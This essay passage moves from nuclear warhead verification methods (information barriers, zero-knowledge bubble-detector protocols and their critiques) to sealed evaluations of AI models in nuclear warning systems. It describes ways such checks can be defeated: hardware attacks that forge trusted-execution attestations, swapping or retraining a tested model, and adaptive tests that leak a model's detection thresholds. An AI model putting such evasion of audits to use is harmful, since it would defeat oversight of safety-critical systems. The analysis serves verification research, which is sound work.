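*Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* describes how American experts demonstrated an information barrier to a Russian delegation on a classified plutonium item. They first measured two unclassified plutonium samples in an open mode to show that the equipment worked, then measured a nuclear weapon component in a secure mode. Afterwards, they let the Russians choose one of the unclassified samples and measured it again in secure mode. Because the Russians already knew what that sample was, they could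 check that the secure mode gave the right answers for it.

Russian engineers at Sarov, a nuclear weapons centre, built a system called the AVNG, which American and Russian observers saw in operation in June 2009. *AVNG System Demonstration* describes a shielded room that kept signals from escaping. According to *Testing the AVNG*, red or green lights showed the results for the same three attributes, with the minimum mass set at 2 kilograms.

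The host has to make sure that the equipment reveals no secrets, and the inspector has to make sure that it displays genuine measurements. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* calls the first task certification and the second authentication. Authentication is difficult because the equipment usually stays with the host, who could tamper with it. Attribute checks have another weakness, because once the two sides agree on thresholds, the host knows exactly which substitutions would pass.

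Shea attributes the end of the initiative mainly to politics. By November 2001 the United States and Russia had almost settled on a model agreement, but the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested than their predecessors. The three parties closed the project in 2002 and declared it a success. Their working group reported no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job, although Shea acknowledges that significant practical issues remained.

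### A warhead check that records no secrets

An information barrier measures the secret and must then hide it. Glaser and colleagues wanted to avoid recording the secret at all, so they drew on zero-knowledge proofs, procedures that convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

An example with marbles shows how someone can prove a fact about a secret without revealing the secret. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she chooses a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If each bag held 30 marbles and each bucket 470, he finds 500 in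 both. He knows that the bags were equal, but he cannot work out how many marbles they held because he never learned how many were already in the buckets.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) describes a way to check that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and strikes an array of bubble detectors, tubes in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the bubbles would normally form an image that reveals the design. To prevent this, the host secretly exposes the detectors beforehand, creating a "preload" of bubbles that is the negative of the image expected from a reference warhead. If the inspected item is genuine, the preload and the image add up to the same total in every detector.

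As an invented example, suppose the agreed total is 5,000 bubbles and a genuine warhead adds 3,200 in one detector. The host preloads that detector with 1,800. After the test the inspector counts about 5,000, which she could have predicted without seeing any warhead, so she learns nothing about the design. If a false item adds only 2,900, the detector shows 4,700. Random variation in the count is about the square root of the total, here 71, so the shortfall of 300 is about four times the expected noise. A fake that differed by only 70 bubbles would be easy to miss. A longer exposure helps, because a real difference grows in proportion to the count, while the noise grows only with the square root of the count.

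The host could still try to cheat by preloading a detector array to match the fake, so the inspector decides at the last moment which array to use on which item. With one reference warhead and one fake, there is an even chance that she uses on each the array meant for the other, and then neither total comes out right. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. In their computer simulations, they replaced tungsten rings with lead and, in another case, removed 543 grams of tungsten, 7 per cent of the total, from part of one ring.

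*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) extended the calculation to more items. If a host presents one genuine reference warhead and *n* − 1 fakes, each with a matching preload, the inspector's random choice pairs the reference correctly with probability 1/*n*. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the inspector misses with probability *β*. The host therefore cheats undetected with a probability of at most 1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*β*. For ten items and a *β* of 0.1, this is 0.19, which the inspector can reduce by repeating the test.

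Philippe and colleagues also built the system, using cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. They put the cubes under an aluminium hood, fired 14-MeV neutrons at them and recorded the result on seven preloaded detectors. They repeated each measurement ten times, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. With a genuine item, the counts varied randomly around that total, as the theory predicted.

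Philippe and colleagues then tried four fakes. They could easily identify a mirror image of the pattern, a pattern with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth fake had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. It produced a deviation that chance would cause 1.3 per cent of the time, which they thought too weak for a firm verdict without more testing. They used no nuclear material, and they tested only one viewing angle and one neutron energy.

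### Objections from Sandia

A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, had reviewed the 2014 design. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues praised the inspector's last-minute choice, which builds confidence even when she cannot examine the equipment. But they pointed out that the method only shows whether objects are alike, so a set of identical empty containers would pass. The inspector needs at least one warhead that she already knows is genuine, and somebody has to guard it between inspections. Glaser and colleagues suggested taking one from a deployed missile.

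The panel also found that a failed test can leak secrets. In the example above, if the neutron source broke down and added nothing, the inspector would count 1,800 and could calculate the secret 3,200. Even successful tests can leak a little if the equipment is slightly misaligned. A bias of 20 bubbles is undetectable in one test, where the noise is 71, but averaging 50 tests reduces the noise to 10 and makes the bias detectable. An inspector would also want to see the equipment reject a fake, but that demonstration would reveal part of the preload.

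Glaser and Goldston proposed a safeguard against such accidents. After the test, the detectors are photographed, but the film is not developed. The host examines the detectors privately and releases them if they contain no secrets. The inspector then counts the bubbles and compares them with the developed photographs, so the host cannot alter the result in between. But the host can refuse to release the detectors, and the Sandia panel warned that letting a host withhold results would reduce the value of the inspector's choice.

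Other researchers have sought more robust designs. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, a filter of unknown thickness hides the object's composition, and the inspector can learn at most the combined mass of object and filter. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) used an imager that detects the neutrons an object emits by itself, so it needs no neutron beam. They showed that it could accept a true match and reject a false one, and are working towards approval for use in nuclear facilities. Marleau had earlier led the Sandia panel's critique of the method.

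### From warheads to AI models

Software is easier to compare than warheads in one respect, because two copies of a file are either identical or not, with no measurement noise. A cryptographic commitment uses this property. It is a short published value that prevents the owner of a secret file from later substituting another. A program computes the value from the file and a secret random number. Changing a single digit of the file gives a completely different value, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the value. The random number stops outsiders from testing a guess, such as that the military is using a particular commercial model.

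*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies cryptographic commitments to warheads. Each warhead would have a "passport", a chain of commitments that records its life cycle. Inspectors could challenge the owner to prove particular entries without publishing the rest.

For an AI model in a warning centre, a sealed evaluation could work as follows:

1. The government publishes a commitment to the model, including its settings and the software that prepares its data.
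2. Outsiders write tests and encrypt them. They do this after the commitment, so the government cannot train the model on the answers.
3. Both sides agree on a scoring program and load it into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs a program out of its operator's sight and issues a signed statement of what was run.
4. The model and the tests enter the sealed part and are decrypted there. The program checks that the model matches the published commitment.
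5. The program runs the tests and releases only an agreed score, for example whether missed attacks and false alarms both stayed below set limits. It then erases everything else.

The outsiders keep their tests secret from the government, which keeps its model secret from them. Anyone can check the signature on the score. A classical zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, is designed so that the checker cannot use it to convince anyone else. The Sandia panel noted that arms control needs the opposite, because both parties want to convince others that they have not faked the result.

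A trusted execution environment is essentially an information barrier built from computer hardware and software. It processes the full secret and relies on isolation to keep it from leaking, so it raises the same problems of certification and authentication. A zero-knowledge proof of a model's output is more like the bubble detectors. The government runs the model on its own computers and produces a mathematical proof that the committed model gave a particular answer to a particular input. The checker doesn't have to trust those computers, but producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model.

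Researchers have built working versions of both methods with public models. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside a trusted execution environment, which their design uses to protect the model from the auditor and the tests from the model's owner. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported that they could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 tests would take a little over ten days on the same equipment. That is fast enough for an audit, but even one proof would take too long for an officer who has a few minutes to judge a warning. A specialised model that classifies radar tracks might be much smaller, and its proofs might therefore take less time.

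Writing good tests would be harder. A warning model reads sensor data, and the format and sensitivity of that data are secret, so outsiders without a clearance could not produce realistic inputs. They could describe events in physical terms, such as a space launch from a given site with the sun low behind it. A classified simulator inside the sealed part could then turn the descriptions into sensor data. The government would have to publish a commitment to the simulator as well, and someone with a clearance would have to check that the simulator was realistic.

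### What a valid score would prove

If the hardware is sound, a valid score proves that a model matching the published commitment got that result on those tests. The public would then know more than it now does about any AI in a nuclear system, though several important questions would remain open.

The government could test one model and install another, or retrain the tested model later. A chain of commitments like the warhead passport could record each new version and its scores. Someone would also have to visit the command centres unannounced and compare the installed files with the latest commitment. They would choose which machines to check at the last moment, as the warhead inspector does with detectors. The check would have to include the alarm threshold and the software around the model, because changing either could alter the warnings even if the model stayed the same.

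**Realism.** Sealing a test to hide its questions from the government does not make those questions resemble a nuclear crisis. Lin gives the example of the false alert of November 1979, which was caused by a realistic simulation of an attack. He argues that an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because the simulation supplied the same data that an attack would produce. Someone had to look beyond those data to recognise the error, and a test set made only of sensor readings would not measure the ability to do that.

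A sealed score also requires a correct answer for every test, which rules out tasks such as forecasting an adversary's response to a nuclear strike.

The score measures only the model, not whether officers notice its mistakes or have time to overrule it. Before a trial with operators, the military could publish a commitment to the trial plan, then later release the agreed results. This would prevent officials from choosing a more flattering measure afterwards, but cleared observers would still have to watch the trial.

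The government would usually own the computer that runs the agreed program and control the room it stands in. In October 2025 university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the keys that sign statements about which program has run. An operator with such keys could forge a statement. An inspector could bring the computer instead, but the government would then worry that it contained a hidden transmitter. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require either side to trust the hardware, but they need the extra computing already described.

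**Leaks from repeated scores.** A pass-or-fail result reveals very little, and a score out of 1,000 reveals somewhat more, but outsiders can learn much more by choosing each new test based on earlier results. For example, if they want to find the brightness at which a model detects a launch, each test can halve the range of possibilities. Ten tests would narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range, close enough for an enemy to exploit. To reduce this risk, the scoring program could limit the number of evaluations and release only totals over many varied tests. Officials might also want to inspect the tests first, but they could then reject embarrassing tests as well as dangerous ones.

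The government might also refuse to publish a bad score, since a record of failures could weaken deterrence. In discussing warheads, the Sandia panel raised the similar possibility that a host might fail a test on purpose to keep others uncertain. Officials could limit such choices by promising in advance to publish every result or to announce every refusal.

### Lin's argument about verification

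All these methods start with a model that a government has declared. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, is concerned with what governments might hide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), he considers agreements in which rivals would give up AI that could help them destroy each other's nuclear forces, for example by finding submarines. He thinks acceptable agreements such as these are very unlikely.

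Lin argues that limits on AI would be harder to verify than earlier arms treaties. Satellites could detect a country building submarines and missile silos or testing its missiles, but most AI work is civilian and takes place indoors. He thinks on-site inspection would add little, because nobody can tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code running on it, and a determined state could easily disguise that code's purpose. A state would also have to give up capabilities it might find useful without knowing whether its rivals had done the same. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command and control, or for any other military purpose, would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

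Sealed methods weaken one step of this argument, because a sound trusted execution environment or zero-knowledge proof lets an inspector establish which program a particular computer ran without viewing the code. Lin's point about disguise is harder to answer, because confirming that a program matches a commitment does not reveal its purpose. His strongest point concerns the computers that a state does not show to inspectors.

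### Checks between rival states

Glaser and Goldston distinguish the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. Their method can show that a declared warhead is genuine, but they set aside the problem of warheads hidden elsewhere. Nearly all the difficulty in verifying a ban on AI lies in checking completeness, because a state that had secretly connected a model to its warning centre would not declare it, and software is far easier to copy and hide than a warhead. Lin is probably right about bans of this kind.

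Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic, but about verifying rules on large-scale AI training. He found that the strongest systems for verifying nuclear treaties had no known major failures, and that each had grown out of a weaker one. He argues that, with enough preparation, states could reduce the problems of verifying these rules to a level they had managed in nuclear arms control. Inspectors would look for data centres with thousands of specialised chips and use mechanisms built into the chips. Lin cites Baker's report, and their conclusions are compatible because a small model that sorts radar tracks can run on a single server, which inspectors would not find by counting data centres.

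*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) states that no method yet exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. By contrast, inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside, and experts on both sides could agree on what the detectors showed. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory but give their own views, call for research on inspections that protect secrets and for agreements on which parts of a system inspectors may see, such as the model, its code, its training data or its logs.

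The United States would also have to agree on hardware with Russia or China, because each side would have little reason to trust a signature from the other's chip. The parties to the Trilateral Initiative dealt with a similar problem by working on the equipment together, which took years. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, so the two countries have no inspection system to which they could add AI.

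Nuclear-armed states might still find a more modest arrangement useful. They could show one another that a declared warning model had passed agreed tests for false alarms, without claiming that no other model existed. The Trilateral Initiative came close to agreement partly because the parties settled for a similarly limited claim about plutonium. Each state already has a strong interest in avoiding its own false alarms, so it has less reason to cheat on such tests than on a ban that would deprive it of a military advantage. The tests would not verify the pledges of human control, because those pledges concern what people do with a model's output.

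### Review within one state

Lin thinks states are much better placed to manage the risks of their own AI. He recommends starting with uses where mistakes have minor consequences, people have time to review the output, there is a clear correct answer and the rest of the system can work without the AI. But he relies on governments' self-restraint and judgement, and does not propose outside checks.

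His objections to treaties are weaker when the inspector belongs to the same country. A legislature can require officials to list every model in NC3 and make a false answer an offence. Auditors with clearances can compare the list with contracts, budgets and network records, and read the code. They could still miss a hidden system, especially since the Pentagon has struggled to compile a complete list of its own AI projects. But officials have less reason to hide a model from their own auditors than from an enemy, and an employee who knows of a hidden model can report it.

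Auditors who can read the code may not need a sealed test to reach their own conclusions. Sealed methods would mainly help people without clearances. University researchers could supply tests that the military's own experts had not thought of, and the public could see a signed score instead of relying on an official's summary. The auditors could confirm what the score does not show, including whether the tested model was the one in service. For a review inside one country, using both methods would be stronger than using either alone.

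Commitments alone would be cheap and would need no special hardware. The panel that completed the secret fail-safe review in 2024 could have published a commitment to its full report. This would not have revealed the report's contents, but if a future government declassified the text, historians could check that no one had altered it. An office that tests AI could do the same with its test plans and failure records. Commitments would expose later changes to a record, but not falsehoods already in it.

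### Trials on classified systems

American experts used an information barrier when they measured the classified weapon component in front of the Russian delegation. The zero-knowledge method has not publicly reached that stage. Philippe and colleagues tested it on metal cubes, and Sweany and colleagues describe their work as a step towards meeting the requirements for nuclear facilities.

The AI trials described above all used public models, not classified military systems. The Pentagon's tests of Anthropic's Claude came closer to real conditions, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers ran them without a published commitment or sealed tests from outsiders. A government could have tried a sealed evaluation in secret, and the public would have no way of knowing.

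A sensible first trial would use a model whose errors would do limited harm and whose predictions can be clearly checked, such as one that predicts when parts of a missile or radio will fail. Maintenance records would show whether the predictions came true, and a leaked score would do less harm than one for a model used in a warning centre. The military could learn how to protect its secrets during a test, and outsiders how to write useful tests. A successful trial would show that the procedure worked on a classified network.
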